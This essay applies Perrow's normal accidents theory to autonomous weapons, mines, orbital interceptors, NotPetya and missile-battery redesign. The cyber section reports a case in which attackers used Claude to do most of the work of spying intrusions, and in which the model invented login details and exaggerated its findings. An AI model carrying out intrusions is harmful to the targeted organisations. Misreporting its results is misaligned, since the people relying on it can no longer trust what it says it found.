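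Debris connects operators who have no other dealings. In 2009 a working Iridium communications satellite hit a dead Russian one and produced about 2,000 pieces large enough to track, which endangered everyone using nearby orbits. Air drag clears debris from lower orbits within months or years, but debris at nearly 800 km, where the satellites collided, can stay for decades. If the system includes the other satellites around it, a large constellation in normal traffic is therefore complex but loosely coupled. A collision would tighten the coupling because operators cannot recall the fragments.

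#### Thirty seconds for a person

Interceptors in orbit would have much less time. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) explains that satellites would detect a missile's launch and pass its path to an interceptor, which would try to hit the missile before it could release a warhead or decoys. The interceptors would be part of Golden Dome, President Trump's programme to defend the United States against missiles. In 2001, Perrow named missile defence in space as a new risky system.

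A missile's engines burn for only three to five minutes. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for the US Congress, calculated that stopping ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together would take 7,800 interceptor satellites. *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that, to be close enough, the satellites would have to orbit at 300 to 500 km, where drag would limit each one's life to about five years.

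Requiring a person to approve each shot would reduce the area that one satellite can protect. Suppose a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds, detection and tracking take 45, and an interceptor averages 5 km a second. The interceptor then has 135 seconds to fly before the engines stop, so it can reach a missile 675 km away. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve the shot, the reach falls to 525 km. The protected area is proportional to the square of that distance, so it shrinks to about 60 per cent of its original size, and the same coverage needs about 65 per cent more satellites.

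For CBO's constellation, that would mean about 5,100 extra satellites, which would cost some $110 billion at CBO's price of $22 million each, before any replacements. This figure is only a rough guide, because CBO made its own assumptions about timing and the calculation ignores the satellites' height and the interceptor's acceleration. But it shows that a government could buy enough satellites to give a person time to decide, and would be under strong financial pressure not to. Granting advance permission to fire during a crisis would be cheaper.

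A rocket carrying a satellite into orbit looks something like a missile at first. Countries usually announce these launches, but the notice has to reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian warning staff treated a Norwegian research rocket as a possible missile, although Norway had announced the launch. A human check could catch such a mistake, while a fully automatic interceptor would need an accurate and current list of launches.

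#### The state of the US programme

No interceptor layer exists yet. Twelve contractors have passed the first of four milestones in a prize competition. That milestone involved ground tests of components and of data transfer from sensors to interceptors. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that flight tests will begin in 2027 and that each team that passes the second milestone will receive $126 million. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told lawmakers that interceptors for this early phase of flight will not go into production if they are too expensive, according to Defense One (2026).

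Golden Dome as a whole is further along. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported in November that the Pentagon aims for a first working capability by summer 2028 and completion in 2035. The 2028 stage focuses on connecting existing defences. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion, while CBO estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would do everything in Trump's order. The Pentagon has released few details, so the two figures may describe different systems.

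Golden Dome's connections may affect its place on Perrow's chart sooner than its interceptors do, because new links between systems from different decades are a likely source of unplanned interactions. A general involved in the first large tests said that they checked software and links from sensors to weapons that may differ from today's, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The programme's deputy director said the command system had "passed with flying colors", but the Pentagon has published little about what the tests involved.

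An interceptor layer in automatic mode during an attack would probably be complex and tightly coupled, assuming the system consists of the warning satellites, interceptors, software, commanders and any civil rockets in flight. Nobody has operated such a layer, so this is the least certain placement in the comparison.

### NotPetya and autonomous cyber operations

On 27 June 2017, destructive code called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The US and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. The code selected and attacked computers without a person approving each one, so it behaved much like an autonomous weapon.

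It spread in four steps:

1. The attackers took over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms used to file Ukrainian taxes, and sent the code out as an update.
2. From each infected computer, the code looked for others on the same network and used a flaw in Windows to enter them. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many computers did not have it.
3. The code also copied passwords from each computer's memory and used them to log in to other machines, including patched ones.
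4. It then scrambled the data and demanded a ransom, but paying could not restore anything.

The third step is a good example of interactive complexity. The patch and the password system each worked as designed, but a company could patch almost every computer and still lose them all, because one unpatched machine might hold an administrator's password.

Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Wired, 2018) describes how the code entered the global network of the Danish shipping company Maersk through a single computer running M.E.Doc in an Odesa office. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that record who may log in to what. Each synchronized its data with the others, so any of them could serve as a backup. But the backups had a common-mode connection, and NotPetya wiped them all except one in Ghana, which an unrelated power cut had disconnected before the attack.

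Greenberg reports that the code took down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. Maersk's staff needed more than two hours to disconnect their whole network. Even a slower worm would have left little time. If a worm started on one computer and the number infected doubled every minute, it would infect about 1,000 computers after ten minutes, 8,000 after 13, and all of the roughly 49,000 machines on a network of Maersk's size within 16.

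Some of the damage was reversible. Maersk rebuilt its servers and computers in about ten days, and meanwhile staff took bookings through private email and messaging apps. This was improvised slack in Perrow's sense. Even so, a White House estimate put the total damage worldwide at about $10 billion.

Whether NotPetya was an accident depends on the victim. The attackers meant to harm Ukraine, so the damage there was deliberate. But the code also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft, which suggests that some of its spread was unintended. NotPetya was highly complex and tightly coupled after its release, if the system is defined as the code, the networks it could reach and the people running them.

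Self-spreading programs can include a kill switch. WannaCry, which infected computers in many countries a month before NotPetya, checked whether a certain web address existed before continuing. Its spread slowed sharply after a researcher registered the address. NotPetya had no similar switch for the whole outbreak.

#### An AI model as the operator

Newer operations use AI to decide what to do next. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including finding weaknesses and stealing data, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a few intrusions succeeded. Claude also invented some login details and exaggerated some of its findings, so the attackers had to check its work.

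Unlike NotPetya, this system did not copy itself from one victim to the next. It ran on Anthropic's servers, so the company could stop it by closing the accounts. The attackers could also wait at each decision without spoiling the operation. If the system includes the attackers, the model and the target networks, it was complex, because one model ran all the intrusions and its users could not always tell what it had really found. Its coupling was loose as long as people approved the main steps. If an AI model ran on the infected computers themselves, the company could not stop it by closing accounts, and the system would lose much of its slack.

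### Sentry guns, vehicle protection and ground robots

The time available to react varies more on land than in the other settings. A rocket-propelled grenade flying at 300 metres a second hits a tank 100 metres away in a third of a second. A person walking towards a guard post from 2 km away takes about 24 minutes to reach it, more than 4,000 times as long.

Israel's Trophy, a vehicle protection system that has defended tanks in combat since 2011, uses radar to detect incoming grenades, rockets and missiles. If it calculates that a projectile will hit the vehicle, it fires a burst of small metal pieces to destroy the projectile. No crew could approve each shot in time, so people can only decide beforehand whether to switch the system on.

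Like a ship's point-defence gun, Trophy is tightly coupled but mostly linear. It attacks only fast objects that are close to its own vehicle and on course to hit it. The main danger, to soldiers or civilians nearby, is serious but foreseeable, and infantry can keep their distance if they know the system is on. This placement applies only to one vehicle and the people near it, and independent evidence is scarce because armies and manufacturers publish few details of failures.

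A sentry gun guards a fixed area and usually has minutes to respond. South Korea's Super aEgis II can find and track a person more than 2 km away, even at night. Its maker, DoDAAM, told the BBC in 2015 that the first version could fire automatically, but customers had asked for safeguards. An operator now has to enter a password before the gun can fire.

The extra time allowed by human approval matters because a sensor cannot easily measure a person's intentions. The border zone between the two Koreas is one of the simplest places to use a sentry gun because it contains few civilians. But North Korean soldiers have sometimes walked across it to defect, and on camera they may look much like attackers. An operator can call out a warning and wait for a response. A single gun that needs approval is mostly linear and loosely coupled, while the same gun in automatic mode would be tightly coupled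 from the moment someone came within range. The placement for automatic mode is an inference, since there is no public record of such a gun killing anyone in that mode.

Ground robots also have time, but they often lose contact with their operators. When Russia tested its armed Uran-9 robot in Syria, operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half, according to a 2018 report from a Russian defence research institute. Buildings and hills block radio signals, and the robot's useful control range in built-up areas was only a few hundred metres.

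A robot on the ground can stop when it loses contact, whereas a drone in the air must keep flying or land. Stopping can let the enemy capture or destroy the robot, but it usually endangers nobody. A single remotely controlled robot that holds fire without a link is therefore mostly linear and loosely coupled. If it searched for targets by itself in a town, it would be more complex and more tightly coupled. Civilians, friendly soldiers and damaged buildings would give it far more to misinterpret than a mine encounters in deep water, and nobody could stop a mistaken shot.

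### Physics or design?

| Setting | Communication | Time for harm to develop | Surroundings | Stopping or undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersea | Slow and unreliable | Minutes for a torpedo, months for a minefield | Noisy, with fairly few vessels | Hard once a mine is armed |
| Space | Usually good | Days for a close approach, minutes for a missile | Many objects on predictable paths | Possible before a collision, not after |
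| Cyber | Fast, but self-spreading code may not need it | Seconds to hours | Connections that nobody has fully mapped | Depends on an off switch and surviving copies |
| Land | Good in the open, poor among buildings | A fraction of a second to hours | People, vehicles and buildings close together | A robot can stop, but a shot cannot |

The placements below use the system boundaries given above.

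| System and operating state | Interactions | Coupling | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minefield, armed, no link | Near the middle | Tight | Published design; Hormuz for recall only |
| Uncrewed submarine on its way to lay mines, out of contact | Mostly linear | Near the middle | Inference |
| Large constellation, automatic avoidance, normal traffic | Complex | Loose | Operating record |
| Orbital interceptors, automatic, under attack | Complex | Tight | Inference about an unbuilt system |
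| NotPetya, after release | Complex | Tight | One well-documented case |
| AI-run spying, people approve main steps | Complex | Loose | One company's report |
| Vehicle protection, automatic, under fire | Mostly linear | Tight | Published design |
| Sentry gun, person approves each shot | Mostly linear | Loose | Published design |
| Ground robot, remote control, holds fire without a link | Mostly linear | Loose | Inference; Uran-9 for loss of contact |

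Physics sets some of these limits. Seawater blocks radio, a missile's engines burn for a few minutes, and a grenade reaches a tank before its crew can react. Software can't change these limits, but engineers can sometimes gain time by adding equipment, as the interceptor calculation shows.

Classifying these systems by setting understates how much their differences depend on design. A minefield is hard to recall partly because seawater impedes signals, but a timer that disarms each mine after a month would work without any signal. A sentry gun fires automatically only if someone builds and enables that mode. In cyber operations, physics does little to slow an attack, so almost all the slack must come from design: separate networks, passwords that give limited access, and backup copies that an infected computer cannot reach.

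## Can redesign move a weapon network out of the dangerous quadrant?

Air traffic control is a precedent for adding slack to a whole system on purpose. Perrow uses it as an example of coupling that loosened over time. Dulac and colleagues, including Nancy Leveson, argue that it is as safe as it is because its designers deliberately decoupled it.

Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, which are take-off and landing, arrival, and the journey between. An aircraft passes from one controller to the next at a limited, planned handover, so most mistakes stay in one sector. Distance also gives controllers time. If one aircraft follows 10 km behind another and flies 100 km/h faster, they have six minutes to notice. Reducing the gap to 5 km would let the route carry about twice as many aircraft but leave controllers only three minutes.

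Only part of this applies to weapons. Airline pilots cooperate with controllers, and their flights can wait on the ground. Dulac and colleagues similarly note that aircraft carriers in peacetime can cancel flying in bad weather without major consequences. In war, the need for speed competes with safety.

### More than backups

Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They agree with him that backups add complexity and encourage people to take risks. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

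But engineers have other methods, and several make a system simpler. They can replace a dangerous material, remove unnecessary functions, decouple parts, or fit interlocks that block an action until some condition is met. Plugs that fit only the right socket prevent wiring errors. Designers also don't have to foresee every accident, because some protections, such as lifeboats, help whatever the cause.

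This answers Perrow's examples well, but his conclusion less well. He did consider massive redesign, but worried that it would make systems less efficient. Dulac and colleagues accept that people often choose complex, tightly coupled designs because these do more, but believe that simpler ones "can usually achieve the same basic goals". Whether this is true of a weapon depends on how much speed and reach its goal requires. Designers can't remove the warhead, but they can leave out a function. For example, a battery built without an automatic mode against aircraft cannot fire at one unless a person decides to.

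### Four measures and their side effects

As far as is publicly known, nobody has compared the measures below in a weapon network, so the effects described here are inferred from how the measures work and from past accidents.

A battery with separate data channels receives evidence that an aircraft is friendly through equipment that shares no components with the radar and software that might label the aircraft hostile. This reduces complexity by removing a common-mode connection. Suppose each of two channels wrongly marks a friendly aircraft as hostile once in 100 times. If their errors are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000 times. If a shared component causes half of each channel's errors, both are wrong about once in 200 times.

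Requiring both channels to agree also means missing more targets. If each recognises 95 per cent of enemy aircraft, both recognise only about 90 per cent. The software that compares them is a new shared part. A channel that fails unnoticed can also mislead the crew, as the identification equipment on the *Gettysburg* did.

**Enforced delays and approval points** loosen coupling if people can use the time. Larwood and colleagues write that an operator who cannot understand a machine's recommendation quickly enough may follow it anyway or, after several such experiences, ignore the machine altogether. An approval point also makes the battery depend on whoever gives approval, and the Iranian crew that shot down an airliner near Tehran reportedly could not reach them. Some missiles leave no time for a delay. Designers could exempt missiles, but the software would have to identify them correctly,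 and Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile.

An interlock could have prevented the shot of 2 April 2003, when an order to ready the launchers had the effect of an order to fire. It would have kept the launchers from becoming ready until the crew had dealt with every waiting target. This reduces complexity because one control can no longer unexpectedly trigger another. But an interlock relies on a sensor or status message, and if that fails, the battery may be unable to fire at a real missile. Crews will want an override for that case. If they leave the override on throughout a war, the interlock does nothing, and officers elsewhere may still be relying on it.

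**Automatic halts** help even when nobody knows what went wrong. A battery might stop firing after an interceptor finds a target much slower than the radar track showed. The halt cannot prevent the first wrong shot, but it loosens coupling by preventing the next. The *Gettysburg* fired its second missile within about a minute of the first, so a halt that waited for a person might well have come too late.

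A halt that stops every launcher is itself a common-mode connection, and an enemy could try to trigger it with decoys. The software may also classify a mass attack as abnormal and trigger the halt. If one shot in 100 wrongly triggers it, a defence that needs 40 shots has a 33 per cent chance of at least one false stop. Limiting the halt to one launcher or one kind of target would reduce the harm from a false stop.

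### What is a safe state for a weapon?

The fifth measure is a defined safe state, which the network enters when it detects a fault or loses contact. Even a nuclear reactor has no perfect safe state, because its core keeps producing heat after shutdown. An air defence battery that holds fire protects friendly aircraft but exposes the people below to any real missile.

A simple calculation shows how much this depends on who is at risk. Let p be the chance that an object is a friendly aircraft and not a missile, A the number of people on board, and B the number a missile would kill. If an interceptor is equally likely to hit either, holding fire leads to fewer expected deaths when:

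p > B / (A + B)

| People aboard | Deaths if it is a missile | Hold fire if the chance it is friendly is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (fighter) | 10 | 83% |
| 150 (airliner) | 10 | 6% |
| 2 (fighter) | 1, with people in shelters | 33% |

The calculation leaves out the law of war, the military value of what is at risk and the danger of escalation, but it still shows why a safe state that applies one rule to every object is a poor one. A faulty battery could stop firing at anything that might be an airliner but continue firing at ballistic missiles, while another battery takes over the objects it no longer engages. Sirens and shelters also help because they make holding fire less dangerous.

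### What the US directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers some of these measures in general terms. It defines failure to include human error, jamming, decoys, unanticipated situations and broken equipment. It requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures, but adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets".

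The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. These limits are similar to those on a loitering munition's search. Operators of a supervised weapon must be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and the controls must show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions off. The directive does not require separate data channels or an automatic halt after abnormal firing.

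The testing rules come closest to Perrow's concerns. Testers have to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour. After a software change, they must look for new operating states, and they may have to retest the whole system if the change affects how the system moves between states. This is the right kind of test for the surprise of 2 April 2003, but that surprise came from a new procedure, so a rule that applies to software changes might not cover it.

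Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks and target objects, not people. The exemption includes networked defence with weapons located away from the base. Some of the networks most likely to be complex and tightly coupled in combat are therefore exempt from senior review, although the testing rules still apply. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber operations.

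The official review examines weapons one at a time, so it may miss problems that arise when they interact. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a single weapon system. That would bring what officially counts as the system closer to what an accident analyst needs to study.

#### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the annual reviews as a way to keep pace with AI. The update was due in early September, so a newer version may have replaced the rules described here.

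The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also contains several new restraints. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how its revised autonomous weapons policy would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also asked about possible harm to allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

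Congress might put stricter rules into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require ways to intervene in or end an attack, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how a weapon chose its targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could help engineers find hidden interactions before they kill anyone. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that would test these weapons. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such protections.

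### One battery, before and after

Suppose a missile battery defends a town and an air base. The system consists of the battery's radar, two operators and four launchers, along with headquarters, neighbouring batteries, the links between them and any friendly aircraft in range. The battery is in automatic mode during an attack by aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles, while friendly fighters are returning to base. The harm considered is the loss of a friendly aircraft.

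In the original design, one computer combines all reports, labels each track and can fire 13 seconds after detection. The designers first calculate how much time a person could have, using the air defence formula given earlier. Interceptors average 1,000 metres per second, and the closest acceptable interception is at 10 km.

| Threat | Speed | Distance when detected | Seconds left for a person |
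|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 250 m/s | 60 km | 177 |
| Low-flying cruise missile | 250 m/s | 25 km | 37 |
| Ballistic missile | 1,500 m/s | 60 km | 10 |

A 20-second delay would fit the first two cases, but if the first interceptor missed the cruise missile and the crew needed five seconds to see this, they would be about 1.4 seconds too late for a second shot. A 15-second delay leaves time for both shots, so the designers choose it for anything slower than 500 metres per second. Because the delay depends on measured speed rather than the computer's label, it still applies to an aircraft that the software mistakes for a missile.

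The designers make four other changes:

- Air controllers send friendly positions and return routes over a separate radio link to a small separate computer. It can block a launch but cannot order one, and it alerts the crew if the link fails.
- Every report names the sensor it came from, so a neighbouring battery cannot repeat one sensor's mistake as if it were confirmation.
- An interlock keeps launchers on standby until the crew have dealt with every waiting target.
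- If an interceptor finds something that does not match its track, the battery stops firing at slow objects until an operator resets it. It continues to defend against fast ones, which is its safe state.

| Question | Before | After, slow objects | After, fast objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared parts | Yes | No | No |
| Feedback | Yes | No | No |
| Indirect information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limited understanding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
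| No delay | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fixed method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No slack | No | No | No |
| Fast spread | Yes | No | Yes |

The original battery is complex and tightly coupled. The redesign lowers its complexity to near the middle of the chart. When the redesigned battery defends against slow objects, it is also loosely coupled, which takes it out of the dangerous quadrant. It is still tightly coupled when it defends against fast objects, so in that case the redesign moves it only to the quadrant's edge.

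Two of the new answers hold only under certain conditions. The answer for "shared parts" changes back to yes if the radar and the separate link both rely on the same satellite signals, because one jammer could then affect both. The answer for "fast spread" is no only if tests show that operators can judge a target in 15 seconds.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and still fired, so a delay alone would probably not have saved the aircraft. The Tornado's identification signal was missing, so the separate link would have had to rely on its planned return route. Blocking launches near friendly aircraft is also risky, because an outdated position report could stop the battery from intercepting a missile aimed at the town.

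### Will armed forces keep the slack?

Slack is useful for other purposes in war, so commanders have reasons to use it up. In the earlier air defence example, a radar that detected a missile at 30 km instead of 15 gave a person 72 seconds to decide instead of 22. If one crew then had to run three batteries during a mass attack, each decision would get 24 seconds, only two more than with detection at 15 km. Opponents also put pressure on commanders to give up slack, because a side that waits may lose its launchers to an opponent that fires first.

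US plans favour speed and integration. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-year sprint to bring the armed forces' scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. The memo, dated 30 November, targets October 2027 for a first working capability. As a one-page schedule, it is evidence of priorities but not of how engineers will design the links between weapons.

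This pressure existed by 2017, when Hall, a US Joint Staff analyst, wrote that the record of automatic defences showed a need for safeguards but warned that outdated policy could give adversaries an advantage. Some existing slack would be easy to remove. Just Security notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy restrict them to semi-autonomous use.

Some safety measures are harder to undo than others. A commander can shorten a software delay in minutes, but adding an automatic mode to a launcher built without one could take months. Designers who expect wartime pressure to undo these measures should therefore build the most important ones into hardware, although armed forces may refuse to buy weapons with limits they cannot remove.

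Accidents also reduce military power. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the new approval rule effectively took the batteries out of the fight. Gallego warns that the United States could lose access to foreign bases and airspace after a serious incident, which would give adversaries a reason to provoke one. These losses come only after an accident, whereas a faster shot can help in every battle. Armed forces are therefore most likely to give up slack against fast missiles and equally fast opponents. They have less reason to do so against slow aircraft detected far away, where the hypothetical battery could wait 15 seconds and still have more than two and a half minutes left.

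## Does a place on the chart explain or predict weapon accidents?

Moving a missile battery out of the dangerous quadrant is worthwhile only if a system's place on the chart is related to its accidents. This is hard to check because Perrow says that a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually have a system accident but gives no rate, so no number of years without one would contradict him.

Silvast and Kelman (2013) conclude in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that apparently nothing could disprove Perrow's theory. A system that has had no accidents could still have one later, and an analyst can change whether an event counts as a normal accident by redrawing the system's boundary. They still want designers to learn the theory, because society keeps building risky systems as if the theory were false.

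Their first objection would no longer apply if the theory predicted a numerical accident rate. Suppose it predicted one system accident per 1,000 years of battery operation. If batteries then ran for a total of 5,000 years without one, that would be strong evidence against the prediction, because a correct prediction would leave less than a 1 in 100 chance of such a record. The second objection is harder to answer, and it is a good reason to set the boundary before looking at the accidents.

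Perrow admitted in a footnote to his book that he may have placed some systems on the chart partly by his rough idea of how often they had system accidents, and he saw no way to avoid this "possible circularity". *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes the footnote at length. He did something similar after the year 2000, when many computers failed to handle the new date but the failures stayed isolated. In *Accidents, Normal* he gives some of the credit to repairs made in advance, but also concludes that the world is less tightly coupled than many people had thought. He may well be right, but a chart adjusted to fit an outcome cannot also predict it. Perrow thought a proper test would need stricter definitions and systems he had not already examined, and autonomous weapons meet at least the second condition.

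### Which accidents does the theory explain?

MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill had borne out Perrow's warnings "perfectly". Perrow counted none of the four as a system accident, because people could have avoided them.

The *Challenger* accident shows how easily the two readings can be confused. Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had a main rubber seal and a backup. Leveson and colleagues explain that the first seal's failure led the second to fail, and that managers had approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the backup. This supports Perrow's point about redundancy, but it doesn't mean the accident was unavoidable.

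Under Perrow's strict definition, the only normal accidents are Three Mile Island, several close calls at other nuclear plants, and some accidents in chemical plants, aircraft and ships that killed people but were not catastrophes. In the purest case, nobody did anything seriously wrong and nobody was under pressure to produce more. Hopkins objects that this is a very small category. It is probably even smaller for weapons, since crews in combat are nearly always under pressure. Of the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns, only the 2003 shootdown of a US Navy F-18 comes close to fitting the definition, and even in that case the Army had ignored warnings about the automatic mode.

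A looser definition would cover more accidents, but the two axes would explain less of each one. Hopkins argues that adding group interests (as Sagan did) and power to the theory replaces it with a different theory.

### Do systems in the dangerous quadrant have more accidents?

Leveson and colleagues say the chart does not match the accident record. Nuclear weapons and commercial aircraft are in the dangerous quadrant, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining is fairly low on the chart but has always been dangerous.

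Perrow can fairly reply that most mining accidents are component failures, which can be frequent in any quadrant, so a total that combines them with system accidents does not test his theory. Leveson and colleagues also count chemical plants as manufacturing, which Perrow placed low, but his chart lists them separately in the dangerous quadrant, so the plants' high accident rate is not evidence against him.

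Two of their other objections are stronger. The first is that the chart compares systems with very different hazards. A bakery is safe mainly because a ruined batch of bread does little harm, however complex the ovens are. The second is that Perrow gives a whole industry one position, although engineers can build the same kind of system in different ways. He puts space missions among the tightly coupled systems, but Leveson and colleagues say that spacecraft designs are conservative and loosely coupled. A single entry for "air defence" would have the same problem, because a Patriot battery has far more slack in manual mode than in automatic mode.

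### Can a good organisation stay safe there?

High reliability theorists claim that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, the management of an electricity grid, and firefighting teams. They found people who constantly looked for signs of failure, distrusted simple explanations and let whoever knew most decide, regardless of rank. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor can call off a landing.

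Leveson and colleagues reply that most of these systems were neither complex nor tightly coupled. The sailor's authority to call off a landing works because there is little other traffic, so calling it off is almost always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from another runway. An air defence crew is often in a worse position, because holding fire can let a real missile through.

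The researchers also chose these organisations for their good safety records, so the studies cannot show that the organisations' habits made them safe. Careless organisations may have had some of the same habits. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues call this test far too lenient, because an organisation that carried out 20,000 dangerous operations a day could have one disaster a day and still pass. They add that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate, and that they found no statistics comparing carriers in peace and war.

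This reply removes much of the best evidence against Perrow. But the same reasoning could protect his theory from any evidence at all, because anyone could reclassify every safe system as loosely coupled. Leveson and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by citing features that anyone can check without knowing the accident record, such as the distance between aircraft. Their argument also implies that the classic studies provide little evidence about whether a good safety culture could protect an automatic weapon network in combat.

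### Does the way forces buy software explain more?

Both theories mostly examine a system after it enters service. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding looks for causes earlier, when officials buy the software and contractors write it. Armed forces have typically used a "waterfall" process, in which officials settle the requirements before contractors design, write and test the software, in that order. The people who will operate it try it only near the end, when major changes are expensive.

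Ding expects this process to cause accidents in three ways. Crews get confusing controls, developers miss dangers because they do not know how crews will use the system, and known faults remain because it is too late to redesign the system. He quotes John Hawley on an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

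He tests the idea on three accidents and one success:

| Case | Evidence for Ding's explanation | Evidence that complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | An engineer at the contractor, RCA, had argued in vain for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending | His managers had some good reasons to refuse, such as limited screen space |
| Patriot, 2003 | The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in training, and nobody had fixed it | Ding accepts that the F-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory best |
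| *John S. McCain*, 2017 | The destroyer had confusing touch-screen steering, and the Navy's own specialists in human factors had no say in modernising it | The crew were exhausted and poorly trained, in a very crowded waterway |
| Kabul airlift, 2021 | An Air Force team that worked closely with users fixed its flight-planning software within 12 hours of an outage | It was a single mission lasting 17 days |

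The *McCain* is probably his best case. The ship turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. Its captain had put the steering system into a backup mode, which let sailors at different stations take control and removed some built-in safeguards. He had grown used to this mode partly because he did not understand some of the automatic functions. His workaround made the ship less safe, whereas high reliability theorists expect experienced people to improve safety by working around bad procedures. In a later Navy survey, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

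Some of the *Vincennes* evidence is also unusually good. Before the shootdown, Congress's auditor had already interviewed people about weak testing of Aegis, so hindsight could not have influenced their answers.

The four cases do not show that the waterfall process causes accidents in general. If most US military software came from this process, it also produced the systems that worked safely. Perrow criticizes accident investigators for the same reason, because they blame conditions A and B without checking the plants that had both and no accident. Only the Kabul case involves a different process, and a failure there might have left an aircraft without a tanker to refuel it, which is very different from shooting down an airliner. All the cases are American, a limit Ding attributes to his access to interviews and archives. A better test would compare weapons whose crews joined the design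 work early with similar weapons whose crews joined late.

Ding's explanation is also compatible with the chart. He suggests that the buying process may be why armed forces end up with complex, tightly coupled systems. If so, it explains how a weapon reached its place on the chart, but leaves open how much that place matters for accidents.

#### The missed Scud at Dhahran

Besides his four main cases, Ding discusses the Patriot battery that failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud in February 1991. The case shows how much an explanation of the failure depends on which events it covers.

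The battery's computer predicted where a missile would be at the next radar pulse and looked only in that area. It counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, much as a third does in decimal, so the computer cut it short. This made every time about one part in a million too small. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) lists the effect:

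| Hours since the last restart | Clock error | Shift in the search area |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.07 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.34 seconds | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours, the missile would be outside the search area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

Skeel points out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the rounding error should have been harmless. Tracking depends on the time between two pulses, and if both times are too small in the same proportion, subtracting one from the other almost cancels the error. But when programmers adapted Patriot to fast missiles for the Gulf conflict, they added a more accurate time conversion in only some of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one. The improvement had made an old, trivial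 error dangerous, which is the kind of hidden interaction Perrow described.

The Army had found the problem two weeks before the attack:

- **11 February:** Israeli data showed that the search area shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours.
- **16 February:** The Army released corrected software.
- **21 February:** It warned crews about "very long run times" but did not say how long that meant.
- **24 February:** The software reached Saudi Arabia, according to Army documents in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991).
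- **25 February:** The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers.
- **26 February:** The software reached Dhahran.

Ding argues that this was not a normal accident, since specialists understood the cause and had a fix. He is right by Perrow's strict definition. The coupling was also much looser than it appears from the last few seconds. The crew had days to prevent the failure by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, but nobody had told them how often to do it.

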